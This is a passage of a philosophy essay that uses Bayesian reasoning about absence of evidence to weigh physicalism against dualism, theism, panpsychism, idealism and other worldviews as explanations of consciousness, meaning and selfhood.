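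Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, named this rule in a 2007 post, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. His example of breaking it comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches in seventeenth-century Germany. If a woman ran away, her accusers said this proved her guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had stopped her from running. But running and staying can't both be evidence of guilt.

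Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, seemed to make the same mistake in 1942. Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage since the attack on Pearl Harbor, and Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" because he thought saboteurs were waiting to strike together.

A more careful version of Warren's idea shows that missing evidence can support one form of a hypothesis while counting against the hypothesis as a whole. Suppose he had thought it equally likely that there were organized saboteurs, disorganized saboteurs or none, and that organized saboteurs would wait while disorganized ones would already have acted. The absence of sabotage would then raise the chance of an organized group from a third to a half, but lower the chance of there being any saboteurs from two thirds to a half.

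### How much does a missing explanation count?

Imagine someone who gives physicalism a 0.7 chance of being true, and who thinks that if it is false, nobody will ever explain experience physically. How far the missing explanation should lower her belief depends on how likely she thought it was that, if physicalism were true, the explanation would still be missing today. If she thought this 90% likely, the calculation is:

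(0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.68

| Chance of a missing explanation by now, if physicalism is true | Belief in physicalism afterward |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 |

Two people can agree that nobody has explained experience, and agree on how plausible physicalism was to begin with, yet reasonably draw very different conclusions because they disagree about how soon an explanation should have turned up.

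Elliott Sober, the philosopher who compared natural selection to a choosy dater, has analyzed the same issue using fossils. He uses the Law of Likelihood, which says that evidence favors whichever hypothesis made it more probable, and that the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. Suppose that if two living species had a common ancestor, animals intermediate between them must have existed, and that without a common ancestor, the chance that such animals existed is only 10%. Suppose also that if they did exist, we had a 1% chance of finding a fossil of them. Finding one would be ten times as likely if the species had a common ancestor as if they didn't. Finding none would be 99% likely with a common ancestor and 99.9% likely without one, a difference so small that gaps in the fossil record count for little against evolution.

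Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, notes that scientists who study the distant past appeal to missing evidence even when they were unlikely to find any. Brewer defends this practice because it leads them to investigate their other assumptions, such as how well a certain kind of rock preserves traces. This is good advice about research, but it doesn't make the result of a poor search stronger evidence.

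Physicalism also comes in different versions, as Warren's saboteur hypothesis did. Some physicalists predict the gap, for example because people have special concepts of experience. Suppose the 0.7 probability of physicalism is split equally between versions that predict the gap and versions on which scientists had an 80% chance of explaining experience by now. The missing explanation would raise belief in the versions that predict the gap from 0.35 to 0.49, while lowering belief in physicalism as a whole from 0.7 to 0.58. A physicalist can't get this benefit by inventing such a version afterward, because its share of the 0.7 has to reflect how plausible it was in its own right. Someone who says that physicalism predicts a permanent gap also can't say that closing the gap would confirm that prediction.

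### Has neuroscience had long enough?

In *The Hornswoggle Problem*, Patricia Churchland (1996) accuses critics such as Chalmers of arguing from ignorance. As she describes it, they argue that science can never explain consciousness because it doesn't understand it now. She compares this to hearing a strange rapping in the woods at night and deciding it must be otherworldly, when it could be a raccoon at the compost bin. Adding "I can't imagine how anyone could explain it" doesn't strengthen the argument, because it only describes what the speaker can imagine.

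Churchland also argues that people are bad at guessing which problems are hard. Astronomers expected a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit to be easy to explain, but explaining it took Einstein's theory of gravity. They thought they might never learn what stars are made of, since nobody could fetch a sample, and then found that each element leaves its own pattern in starlight. Many biologists thought they had to work out how proteins fold before they could understand how parents pass on traits. But in 1953 the structure of DNA showed them the basics of how inheritance works, when they still knew very little about folding.

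These examples are a good reason to put the chance of a missing explanation nearer 0.9 than 0.5. Neuroscientists can't yet explain much more ordinary things. Churchland mentions that a person's signature is recognizably the same whether they write it with either hand, a foot or the mouth, and that nobody knew how the brain managed this. But she concedes that we would be in a different position if neuroscience were as advanced as molecular biology. The rule likewise implies that the more neuroscientists explain about the brain without explaining experience, the more the missing explanation counts against physicalism.

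Her charge of arguing from ignorance is less fair. In a review of one of her later books for The New York Review of Books, McGinn replied that his argument was about particular features of consciousness and human intelligence, and that he had never inferred future ignorance from present ignorance. Someone who can remember seven-digit numbers can know, without trying, that he will never memorize a thousand-digit one. Chalmers's argument from structure and dynamics isn't an argument from missing evidence either. These arguments may be wrong, but pointing out that science is young doesn't answer them.

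Critics can also be more precise about what is missing: nobody can say what would count as an explanation of how the brain produces pain. Nobody has explained how the brain produces a signature either, but people know roughly what that explanation would look like. A physicalist who didn't predict the gap should find this more surprising than the lack of an explanation alone, and should lower her confidence in physicalism further.

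### What happened to the vitalists?

Naturalists often answer that people once thought the same about life. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett imagines a vitalist who tells molecular biologists that reproduction, growth and self-repair are the easy problems, and that life itself is the hard one. Dennett thinks the vitalist is confused, because being alive is nothing more than such things. He also thinks Chalmers hasn't shown that consciousness is any different.

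Chalmers replies in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* that Dennett had to make up his vitalist, because real vitalists' doubts were about functions. Churchland's high school biology teacher may come closer to Dennett's vitalist. He said he couldn't imagine how to get living things out of dead molecules, though a detailed account of how cells work might well have satisfied him. Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, also thinks the comparison with vitalism has merit.

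The historical record is more mixed than either side suggests. LaPorte (2008), in *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?*, shows that "vitalism" covered several claims, which did not all turn out the same way.

| What vitalists claimed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only living things can make organic chemicals. | Chemists made them in the laboratory. |
| Living bodies contain special forces, on a par with gravity. | Scientists never found these forces. |
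| Something beyond physics and chemistry guides the growth of an embryo. | Biologists rejected this, mostly before they understood the mechanisms. |
| Experience belongs to an immaterial life spirit. | No discovery about mechanisms has settled this. |

Even the claim about chemicals lasted for decades. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, without using a living body. But one of his ingredients came from animal horn, so a doubter could still say that life was necessary. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from purely inorganic materials, and vitalists turned to other claims. In 1891 Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a dividing sea urchin egg, and each grew into a whole animal. He concluded that no mechanism could be responsible.

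LaPorte argues that the history of vitalism gives little reason to hope that the explanatory gap can be closed. Wöhler and his opponents disagreed about what chemicals could do, and an experiment could show who was right. Nobody has an experiment of that kind for the link between C-fibers and pain. The vitalist argument about experience, which L. R. Wheeler was still using in 1939, raises the same problem that is now called the hard problem.

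LaPorte is right that the history of vitalism doesn't show that the gap will close, but it does show that natural explanations can take a very long time. Biologists needed 125 years to get from artificial urea to the structure of DNA, so naturalists have no reason to be alarmed that experience is still unexplained. The many successes of natural explanation also make it reasonable to start out fairly confident in physicalism, but how confident depends on how closely experience resembles reproduction or digestion, which the two sides dispute.

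### A net with big holes

The physicist Arthur Eddington imagined someone who nets fish from a lake and finds that all of them are longer than a certain length. If the holes in the net are too big to hold shorter fish, this catch would be just as likely whether or not the lake was full of small ones. Sober uses this example to show that how we got our evidence affects what it supports.

Critics could say that science is like Eddington's net, which can't catch fish smaller than its mesh. If scientists accept only natural causes, they will report only natural causes, whatever else exists. This would be a strong objection if scientists had never considered other kinds of cause, but they have. Driesch, a respected embryologist, proposed an immaterial factor. His colleagues rejected it because it explained little and because they expected to find mechanisms, which they later did. Anything that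 regularly affects what bodies do should also be fairly easy to detect.

Researchers can record only what people say and how their brains and bodies behave, so they would miss anything that makes no difference to what bodies do. They would also miss the felt quality of pain, if it is more than what pain does. The success of science is therefore good evidence against extra causes in living things, but much weaker evidence that experience has a physical explanation.

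### Explaining which self is mine

Nobody has found a physical explanation of why I am this person, beyond the history of how this person came to exist. If physicalism is true, this is what we should expect. A physicalist who thinks that I am an organism believes there is nothing further to explain. If that is right, the failure to find a further explanation doesn't reveal a gap in physicalism.

If physicalism is false, a physical explanation will also be missing. The absence is about equally likely under both hypotheses, so it isn't evidence for either. Someone who believes there is a further fact needs a positive argument for it, such as List's or Himma's.

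The lack of an answer to why I am this person rather than someone else would count as evidence against physicalism if physicalists had promised an answer and scientists had spent decades looking for it. But it isn't clear what they would look for, since no brain scan would come out differently if I were someone else.

### Traces of a soul

Physiologists have found no sign of souls moving neurons, but they haven't looked everywhere.

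Suppose someone initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to the existence of souls that move bodies, and physiologists have found no sign of them. If she thinks physiologists would have had a 50% chance of noticing the souls' effects by now, her probability should drop to 0.11. If she thinks the effects are so slight that the chance was only 10%, it should drop to 0.18. The youth of the science helps the dualist here, just as it helped the physicalist with experience. A physicalist who says neuroscience is too young to have explained pain can't also reject souls on the grounds that it has already searched the whole brain.

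The two cases aren't quite the same, because detecting an unexplained movement is usually easier than explaining one. Astronomers noticed that Mercury was off course more than fifty years before Einstein explained why. If souls had large effects, physiologists could have noticed them without knowing the cause. So the lack of traces is probably stronger evidence against souls with large effects than the lack of an explanation is against physicalism.

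If experiences have no physical effects, the absence of physical traces is not evidence against them. The same is true of List's first-personal facts. But future measurements can't support belief in either, because a measurement can support a view only if a different result could have counted against it.

### Minds without brains

Some people do claim to have evidence of minds without brains. In a prizewinning essay for the Bigelow Institute's contest for the best evidence that people survive death, Michael Nahm listed 15 important cases of children who seemed to remember earlier lives. In each, investigators began work before the child's family met the dead person's family, so the families couldn't have swapped details.

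In *Answering More of the Same*, Augustine (2022) replies that researchers haven't ruled out ordinary explanations. For example, an interpreter who believes in reincarnation might unintentionally improve a child's story. Nahm has a good answer to that particular worry, which is that native speakers recorded many of the cases and different interpreters got the same details.

But Augustine also argues that ruling out ordinary explanations isn't enough. To show that a missile brought down a plane, investigators have to find fragments of the missile, not just exclude pilot error, bad weather and sparks in the fuel tank. Excluding other causes does make a missile more likely, but it also makes every cause that nobody has thought of more likely. The same objection applies to anyone who believes in souls only because physics hasn't explained experience. At best, they have excluded some explanations,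 and they still need positive evidence of souls.

How much should the lack of reliable reports count? Sudduth points out that survival after death doesn't by itself predict any of the evidence that people cite for it. To predict messages through mediums, we have to add assumptions about what the dead remember, what they want and whether they can reach us. Sober similarly criticized arguments for a designer of living things because we don't know what a designer would want to make.

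Sudduth's point weakens the case both for and against survival. If we can't say what the dead would do, we can't infer much from their silence. The absence of evidence counts heavily only against specific claims, such as the claim that thousands of mediums can talk to the dead. If they could, someone should have produced a clear success under controlled conditions by now. But if a dead person survives without memories or any way to communicate, we would never have heard from them.

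None of this tests physicalism in particular, because Augustine argues only that human minds need brains. Chalmers could agree with that, and Augustine himself leans toward Russellian monism.

### Who has to prove what?

Naturalists often say that the burden of proof is on their critics. *Worldview Naturalism in a Nutshell* (Center for Naturalism, 2008) is a short statement of this position. In the comments below it, the naturalist Tom Clark says he sees no reason to believe in anything without good evidence, and so believes the supernatural doesn't exist. A reader objects that molecules existed before anyone had instruments to detect them. Clark answers that undetected things might exist, but that we aren't justified in supposing they do.

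Clark's answer is sensible, but it supports suspending judgment rather than believing that nothing supernatural exists. To justify disbelief, he needs either a search that would probably have found the supernatural if it existed or a reason to think it unlikely from the start.

*Metaphysical Naturalism and Consciousness* offers a reason of the second kind. It accepts naturalism "by default" because everyone already accepts that physical things exist, and physical explanations have kept replacing supernatural ones. It also says that someone having two different experiences while in exactly the same brain state would count against naturalism. This test is fair, but it puts naturalism at little risk. Nobody could confirm that two brain states were exactly the same, and Chalmers, who thinks that laws connect brains with experiences, doesn't expect such a case either. The absence of such a case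 counts only against dualists who think that experience can vary independently of the brain.

Dennett tries to put the burden of proof on Chalmers too. Physicists added charge to their list of basic properties because they had independent evidence for it, and Dennett asks what independent evidence there is for adding experience. Without any, he says, we might as well make cuteness a basic property of physics. Chalmers answers that experience is one of the things that need explaining, not something he introduced to explain something else. He is right about that, so he doesn't have to prove that pain exists, but he still has to show that it is non-physical. The fact that people feel pain isn't enough to show this.

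Courts need a burden of proof because they have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, but elsewhere people can remain unsure. The burden is heaviest for detailed claims, because anyone can invent a thousand incompatible stories about undetectable souls, and at most one of them can be true. This is a good reason to disbelieve any particular story that has no evidence for it, but not to disbelieve the much vaguer claim that something exists beyond nature, which would be true if any of the stories were. Critics are right that missing evidence can't refute such a vague claim, but its vagueness also prevents it from explaining why a burn hurts.

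## Do rival worldviews explain more?

Critics of naturalism who think brain mechanisms don't adequately explain why a burn hurts need to offer a definite alternative. Physicalists can't derive pain from the firing of C-fibers, but this favors a rival worldview only if the rival makes pain less surprising or leaves less unexplained overall.

Most rivals to physicalism treat mind as basic rather than deriving it from anything else. That alone explains very little. In a play by Molière, a student doctor says that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Saying that people have experiences because reality is experiential isn't much better. Physicists treat charge as basic too, but with charge and a few laws they can predict how magnets, batteries and lightning behave. A rival should also explain more, such as which things have experiences, or why injuries hurt rather than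 tickle.

### Did a mind come first?

Theists believe that one mind, God's, existed before any brain. The philosophers Richard Swinburne and J. P. Moreland argue from consciousness to God. According to *Arguing to Theism from Consciousness*, philosophers who argue this way usually begin with dualism and then claim that God best explains the regular connections between brain events and experiences. Swinburne adds that God is a simple hypothesis, because a being with unlimited power and knowledge has no limits that need explaining.

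The paper itself offers a different argument, which uses probability and is meant to work whether or not dualism is true. Imagine an agnostic who gives theism and naturalism a 50% chance each. Suppose that conscious creatures had a 75% chance of existing if there is a God and a 50% chance if there isn't. Learning that they exist raises the probability of theism to:

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6

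The paper describes this evidence as weak, so it also gives a stronger version of the argument that takes the actual laws of nature for granted. That assumption excludes the possibility that God creates nothing, as well as godless universes whose laws make consciousness easy to produce. If the evidence then had a 90% chance of occurring if God exists and a 10% chance otherwise, for example, the probability of theism would rise from 50% to 90%.

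The paper suggests that a loving God would want conscious creatures in order to have relationships with them. Oppy has objected that plenty of people have no interest in meaningful relationships and no desire to bring anyone into existence. The paper replies that those people aren't perfectly loving. That is fair, but "a perfectly loving creator" is a more specific hypothesis than "a creator", so it should start with a lower probability.

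The low figure for naturalism is more doubtful. Physicalists think that a brain like Anna's couldn't exist without experience, so for them the only open question is whether such brains were likely to evolve. Someone who picks a low figure because they can't see how a brain could feel anything is relying on the explanatory gap again.

Theists also have to account for the rest of the evidence. God could have made minds that don't need brains, as many theists think God did with angels. Yet the minds we know about depend so heavily on brains that a blow to the head can knock a person unconscious. A physicalist would expect this. The existence of experience might therefore favor theism, while the facts about where it occurs favor naturalism.

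In *No Competition for Naturalism*, Clark criticizes the theists Stewart Goetz and Charles Taliaferro, who argue that theism has less trouble with consciousness because it doesn't derive minds from anything mindless. They add that physicists treat some properties of particles as basic, so theists may treat God's power to act as basic too. Clark answers that physicists have evidence for those properties, while Goetz and Taliaferro can't say how a soul moves a body. He also complains that they use God as an explanation without explaining God.

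The complaint about God's origin is the weakest part of Clark's reply. Naturalists stop at something unexplained too, and Oppy himself thinks nothing could cause the whole of causal reality. The better objection is that theists stop at a mind, which is the kind of thing they set out to explain.

### Why doesn't a burn feel like chocolate?

Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett base their argument for theism on how well experiences fit behavior, which they call psychophysical harmony. For example, pain feels bad, which gives people a good reason to pull away from what hurts them, and they do pull away. People who say they are seeing red are usually having an experience of red. Their abstract, quoted in a forum question titled *Does psychophysical harmony strongly point toward theism?*, describes these correlations as strikingly fortunate.

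We can apparently imagine a world in which burns feel like eating chocolate, but people still scream and run for cold water. To explain why our world isn't like that, Crummett told Premier Unbelievable, a Christian outlet, that a benevolent God might want people to be able to respond rationally to things.

William James thought that natural selection could explain the match if feelings affect what animals do, but this explanation assumes that agony repels animals and pleasure attracts them. If the laws connecting minds and brains had made agony attract and pleasure repel, natural selection would have attached agony to food and pleasure to injury, and the animals would have survived just as well. A dualist who thinks that feelings move bodies still has to explain why agony repels. The description of Counter Apologetics' *The Argument from Psychophysical Harmony*, a podcast episode with Crummett,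 calls harmony a puzzle for all or nearly all views of the mind.

Functionalists have the simplest answer, which is that a state animals sought out wouldn't be agony. Critics will reply that this leaves out how agony feels, which brings back the argument about zombies.

Appealing to God doesn't clearly solve the puzzle either. Theists believe that what God intends happens and that what God believes is true, so their view already includes a remarkable fit between God's mind and everything else. They can say God has this nature necessarily, but physicalists can also say that the link between pain and C-fibers is necessary. Theists who find that answer unsatisfying should find their own unsatisfying too. We would also expect a benevolent God to spare people pain that does them no good, such as pain in a limb they have lost.

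Even if the argument works, it doesn't single out God. The podcast description mentions two alternatives that harmony may support equally well. One is axiarchism, the view that the world exists because it is good that it exists. The other is natural teleology, the view that nature itself tends toward certain outcomes.

### Nagel's *Mind and Cosmos*

Nagel, an atheist, proposed natural teleology in his 2012 book *Mind and Cosmos*. He reasoned that if physics can't explain consciousness, and conscious animals evolved, then physics can't fully explain evolution. He thought that reason and value raised similar problems. He suggested that some laws of nature may favor the development of life and minds. If physics allows several futures, those that lead toward minds would be more likely than physics alone implies.

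Nagel's book had a hostile reception. In The Nation, Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg objected that Nagel was attacking a kind of reductionism that few philosophers or scientists accept. In Boston Review, Elliott Sober questioned Nagel's demand that science show consciousness was likely to appear. Historians, for example, can explain how a war broke out without showing that it was likely a century earlier.

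Sober's objection works against Nagel's argument about probability, but it doesn't explain why brains feel anything once they exist. Nagel's own proposal, which he presented as speculation, doesn't explain this either. A tendency toward consciousness might explain why suitable brains evolved, but not what makes them suitable. Nagel also didn't say how strong the tendency is or how anyone could detect it, so biologists have nothing to test.

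### Adding laws to physics

Chalmers calls his view naturalistic dualism. He doesn't claim to know the psychophysical laws, his term for the basic laws that connect brains with experiences, but he has suggested what one of them might imply.

If surgeons replaced Anna's neurons one by one with chips that did exactly the same job, her behavior would never change. If her experience of red slowly faded, she would still insist that tomatoes looked as bright as ever, and she would be wrong about her own experience even though her reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that systems with the same detailed functional organization have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. On this view, Levine's hydraulic aliens would feel pain if their valves were organized in the same way as our neurons.

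This is more informative than calling experience basic. But the argument rests on a judgment about what is plausible, since Anna would say the same things whether or not her experience faded. Chalmers also has to leave the laws unexplained. In *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony*, Schmid asks why those laws fit the universe well enough to produce any experiences. A law might have linked experience only to a kind of matter that never forms, and then nobody would have felt anything.

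Many philosophers would still call Chalmers's view naturalistic, because it includes no gods or souls and scientists could look for the laws it proposes. A physicalist who accepts as a brute fact that pain is the firing of C-fibers needs about as many unexplained identities as Chalmers needs laws, but she can more easily explain how pain makes people pull their hands away.

### Is one mystery a fair price?

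A physicalist could stop trying to explain experience and accept it as a brute fact. She would still have a worldview that explains eclipses, infections and the evolution of the eye. Every worldview leaves something unexplained, so this may seem reasonable.

A physicalist who accepts as a brute fact that pain *is* the firing of C-fibers is still a physicalist, because everything she believes in is still physical. If she accepts instead that the firing *produces* something nonphysical, she has become a dualist, like Chalmers, because physicalism is a claim about everything and one exception makes it false.

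The mystery matters a great deal because it includes every joy and sorrow that anyone has ever felt, but it may still involve only a few brute facts. A few laws cover the motions of all the planets, and a few might cover all joys and sorrows. Nobody has written those laws down, though, so a naturalist can't yet know whether she has accepted a few brute facts or millions.

Some people who give up physicalism because of this gap become religious, but religion doesn't follow from the gap. They could instead accept Chalmers's laws connecting physical processes to experience, or conclude that all matter has some form of mind.

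### Twelve people and a sentence

Panpsychists think that the basic constituents of matter have very simple experiences. There would be something it was like to be an electron, though it would experience nothing as complex as a toothache or an opinion. Many panpsychists are also Russellian monists, so they can say that experience is the inner nature of matter and helps to move bodies without any change to physics.

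The difficulty for panpsychism is explaining how small subjects of experience combine into a large one. In 1890 William James imagined giving twelve people one word each from a twelve-word sentence. However hard each person thinks about their word, nobody thinks of the whole sentence. Similarly, billions of tiny experiences in Anna's brain don't obviously add up to her toothache. Philosophers call this the combination problem, and *Position* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026) lists it as the main challenge for panpsychism.

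The combination problem is especially awkward for panpsychists who reject physicalism because zombies are conceivable. We can also conceive of a body in which every particle has its own tiny experience but the body as a whole feels nothing. If the conceivability of zombies refutes physicalism, the conceivability of such a body should refute the claim that small experiences are enough to make up ours. Panpsychists can answer that people don't know enough about these tiny experiences to see how they combine, but physicalists have said much the same about brains.

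Panpsychists could add a rule about which collections of particles become subjects, such as the one in integrated information theory. List (2022) explains in *The many-worlds theory of consciousness* that, under this rule, experience occurs wherever the integration of information reaches a local maximum, as it presumably does in a waking cortex but not in a fridge. Such a rule might be correct, but it would be another basic law, and panpsychists had hoped to do without laws that create new subjects.

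Some Russellian monists think that the inner nature of matter isn't itself experience. They don't have to say that electrons are conscious, but they still face the original problem of explaining how something without experience makes up something with it.

### Could matter be the appearance?

Idealists believe that only minds and their experiences are basic, and that matter is how these appear. One argument for idealism is that people know about everything, including rocks and stars, through experience. Experience may therefore be the best place to start an inquiry, but it doesn't follow that rocks consist of it, because a thing doesn't have to be made of whatever people use to learn about it.

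Bernardo Kastrup's analytic idealism, the best-known recent version, is the view that there is a single universal consciousness. On this view, Anna and Ben are like two whirlpools in one ocean, and Anna's brain is what her whirlpool looks like from outside. Damage to her brain goes with changes in her mind because they are the same event, seen from outside and from inside. Kastrup doesn't have to explain how matter produces mind, but he does have to explain why one consciousness would divide into many that can't read one another's thoughts. Bekkers and Ciaunica call this the dissociation problem.

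They defend their own variant, biological idealism, in which only living bodies that maintain themselves can be subjects. They use it to argue that AI systems aren't conscious. They distinguish how things feel from a deeper kind of experience, which is undergoing the process of life. Someone who loses a toe under anesthesia feels nothing at the time but still undergoes the loss.

This makes the hard problem look easier than it is. A tree also undergoes the loss of a branch. The problem is to explain why some living things feel anything, when an anesthetized patient is alive and doesn't. Bekkers and Ciaunica accept that observations alone can't decide between worldviews, but argue that idealism is simpler and more coherent. Idealism does have fewer basic ingredients than dualism, but physicalism does too.

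### A world for each subject

List's theory starts from the first-personal facts that he thinks physicalists and dualists both leave out. Suppose Anna sees a tomato while Ben smells coffee. They share a third-personal world, ω, which contains every fact that is the same from all points of view. Anna has a perspective, π, and Ben has another, π′. According to List, Anna's experiences belong to a world of her own, the pair ⟨ω, π⟩, and Ben's belong to ⟨ω, π′⟩. He holds that both worlds are real, but only hers is present to Anna. The theory doesn't depend on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

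List can use this structure to explain some features of experience. Anna can't feel what Ben feels because his experiences belong to a different world. What she sees and hears forms a single experience because it all belongs to her world. And her world, unlike ω, includes the fact that she is the one seeing the tomato.

But List defines a perspective as whatever it takes to settle everything a subject experiences, so to posit a perspective π is already to posit experience. With his theory we can say where experiences belong, but not why Anna's brain comes with a perspective and her kidney doesn't. List leaves that to scientific theories, which he treats as proposals about which perspectives can go with which physical conditions. He therefore needs psychophysical laws as much as Chalmers does.

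List also reverses the physicalist order of dependence, so that the third-personal world supervenes on the first-personal ones. This follows from including ω in each pair. Similarly, a street map without a "you are here" dot supervenes on the same map with the dot, but that does not make the dot more basic than the streets. List's definition of supervenience also requires every possible third-personal world to come with at least one perspective, which seems to rule out a universe containing only rocks.

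In their 2026 paper, DeBrota and List admit that giving up a single objective world might seem ad hoc and too drastic if consciousness were the only reason to do it. They argue that quantum mechanics, under certain assumptions, also gives reason to doubt that there is such a world. If those assumptions are right, giving it up is easier to justify. But List's theory would still not explain why any physical system has a point of view.

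### Can we just widen "nature"?

Liberal naturalists think the problem comes from too narrow an idea of nature. If nature contains only what physics and neighboring sciences describe, philosophers have to either reduce minds, meanings and values to something else or deny that they exist. Spiegel (2022), in *Liberal Naturalism with(out) Reenchantment*, doubts that either approach has succeeded. He proposes counting minds, norms, numbers and persons as natural from the start, so that philosophers don't have to do either.

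It is sensible to call some things natural even though physics doesn't describe them. No physics textbook mentions checkmate, but nobody thinks checkmate is supernatural. We understand how the pieces, the rules and the players make a position checkmate. Meaning may turn out to be similar if one of the theories about frogs and horses succeeds. Experience is different. Pain is probably natural, but calling it natural doesn't explain why a burn hurts.

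Philosophers disagree about whether widening nature completes naturalism or abandons it. Ram Neta has challenged liberal naturalists to show that there is a position between ordinary scientific naturalism and belief in the supernatural. Spiegel concedes that he has no conclusive argument against someone who insists that a mind science can't account for is supernatural. He thinks the two sides disagree about the concept of nature.

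Whether a wider naturalism keeps its main idea depends on how far one widens it. According to Clark, Goetz and Taliaferro distinguish strict naturalists, who follow the physical sciences, from broad naturalists, who also accept what psychology and history describe. Broad naturalists complete naturalism without changing its main idea, because psychologists and historians also test their claims against evidence. Spiegel goes further, defining liberal naturalism as the view that everything that isn't supernatural is part of nature, which he says is compatible with belief in God. Anyone who allows for God gives up the claim that only natural things exist.

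### What about meaning and selves?

The rival worldviews are mainly attempts to explain experience, and most of them explain less about why thoughts are about things or why each of us is a particular person.

| View | Experience | Intentionality | Selfhood | Main brute fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theism | God wanted conscious creatures | God made minds that can think | God made each person, often by creating a soul | God's mind |
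| Chalmers's dualism | Laws link it to brains | No new account required by the laws | Each subject goes with a brain | The laws |
| Panpsychism | Matter already has it | No account of its own | Small subjects form larger ones | How they combine |
| Idealism | It is basic | No account of its own | One mind divides, in Kastrup's version | Why it divides |
| List's many worlds | It comes with each perspective | No account of its own | A fact in my own world | Which perspectives exist |
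| Liberal naturalism | Part of nature | Part of nature | Persons are part of nature | Why nature includes them |

Theists appear to do best on intentionality, since God could have designed people to think about the world, but this explanation relies on God's own intentionality. If Anna's thoughts are about horses because God meant them to be, God's intention must already have been about horses. Kripke's question about what makes someone mean plus rather than quus applies to God's thoughts too. Theists can say that God's thoughts have their meaning by nature, but that leaves meaning as unexplained as before.

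Panpsychists and idealists don't explain any better how a mental state can be about something. Even if an electron feels something, the feeling isn't about horses, and putting many such feelings together doesn't obviously make them about anything. Some philosophers think meaning comes from experience, but that idea is compatible with almost any view in the table, including physicalism. Theories like Shea's may be incomplete, but they at least give reasons why a frog's brain state is about a fly.

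Theists who believe in souls have to explain what pairs a particular soul with a particular body (the pairing problem), while panpsychists and many idealists have to explain where one subject stops and the next begins. List's theory includes the fact that I am this person, but doesn't explain why it is true. A naturalist who thinks I am an organism can at least explain how that organism came to exist.

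### Is every option strange?

In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel argues that every developed theory of how minds fit into the world conflicts badly with common sense, and that none has enough support to compel belief. He applies this to materialism too, the theory he favors.

Materialists have to say what makes a state pain. If pain requires neurons like ours, then intelligent aliens who scream when injured may not feel any. If it requires only the right organization, a system made of beer cans could be in agony. David Lewis suggested that whether a state is pain also depends on what that state normally does in the creature's species. But if most of the species lived on a distant planet and suddenly died, what is normal for the species could change, and a survivor here could immediately stop being in pain although nothing in her body had changed.

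Schwitzgebel also argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. He imagines clever sea creatures whose detached limbs think together by exchanging light signals. Materialists should accept that such a creature could have experiences even though its parts don't touch. The United States also monitors itself, responds to threats and has parts that exchange huge amounts of information. A materialist can add a condition for consciousness that excludes it, but Schwitzgebel thinks each such condition has strange results of its own.

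Dualists have to say which animals have souls. If only humans do, and experience requires a soul, then dogs don't feel pain. If everything has a soul, then even viruses have one. A sharp line between animals with souls and animals without them could fall between toads and frogs, but without a sharp line, some animals would have half a soul. Idealism is strange from the outset, and so are views like Chalmers's, on which even a thermostat may have some very simple form of experience.

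If this is right, critics can't reject physicalism just because it has bizarre consequences, and naturalists can't reject souls for that reason either. All the options conflict with common sense, yet one of them, or something like it, must be true.

Schwitzgebel has three main reasons for thinking that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. First, no instrument detects consciousness in a way that all sides would accept, and choosing the simplest theory doesn't help, since that may be the theory that only one's own mind exists. Second, physicists still disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics and how to reconcile it with relativity, and people who don't understand the universe can't be sure how minds fit into it. Third, experts who know the arguments well disagree. He compares them to the best judges of racehorses, each of whom knows something the others don't. A judge whose peers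 pick different horses should worry, even if she is still inclined to bet on her own choice.

Schwitzgebel concludes that none of the broad options (materialism, dualism, idealism, and the views that combine or reject them) deserves much more than 50% confidence, and that more specific theories deserve less. This is a reasonable warning, though the exact figure is a matter of judgment. Expert disagreement is a weaker reason for doubt when some experts have answered the others' objections, and a theory that explains how pain moves a hand has an advantage over one that can't. Schwitzgebel himself doesn't rate all theories equally. He says the view that people have immaterial souls for exactly seventeen minutes on their eighteenth birthday deserves almost no confidence.
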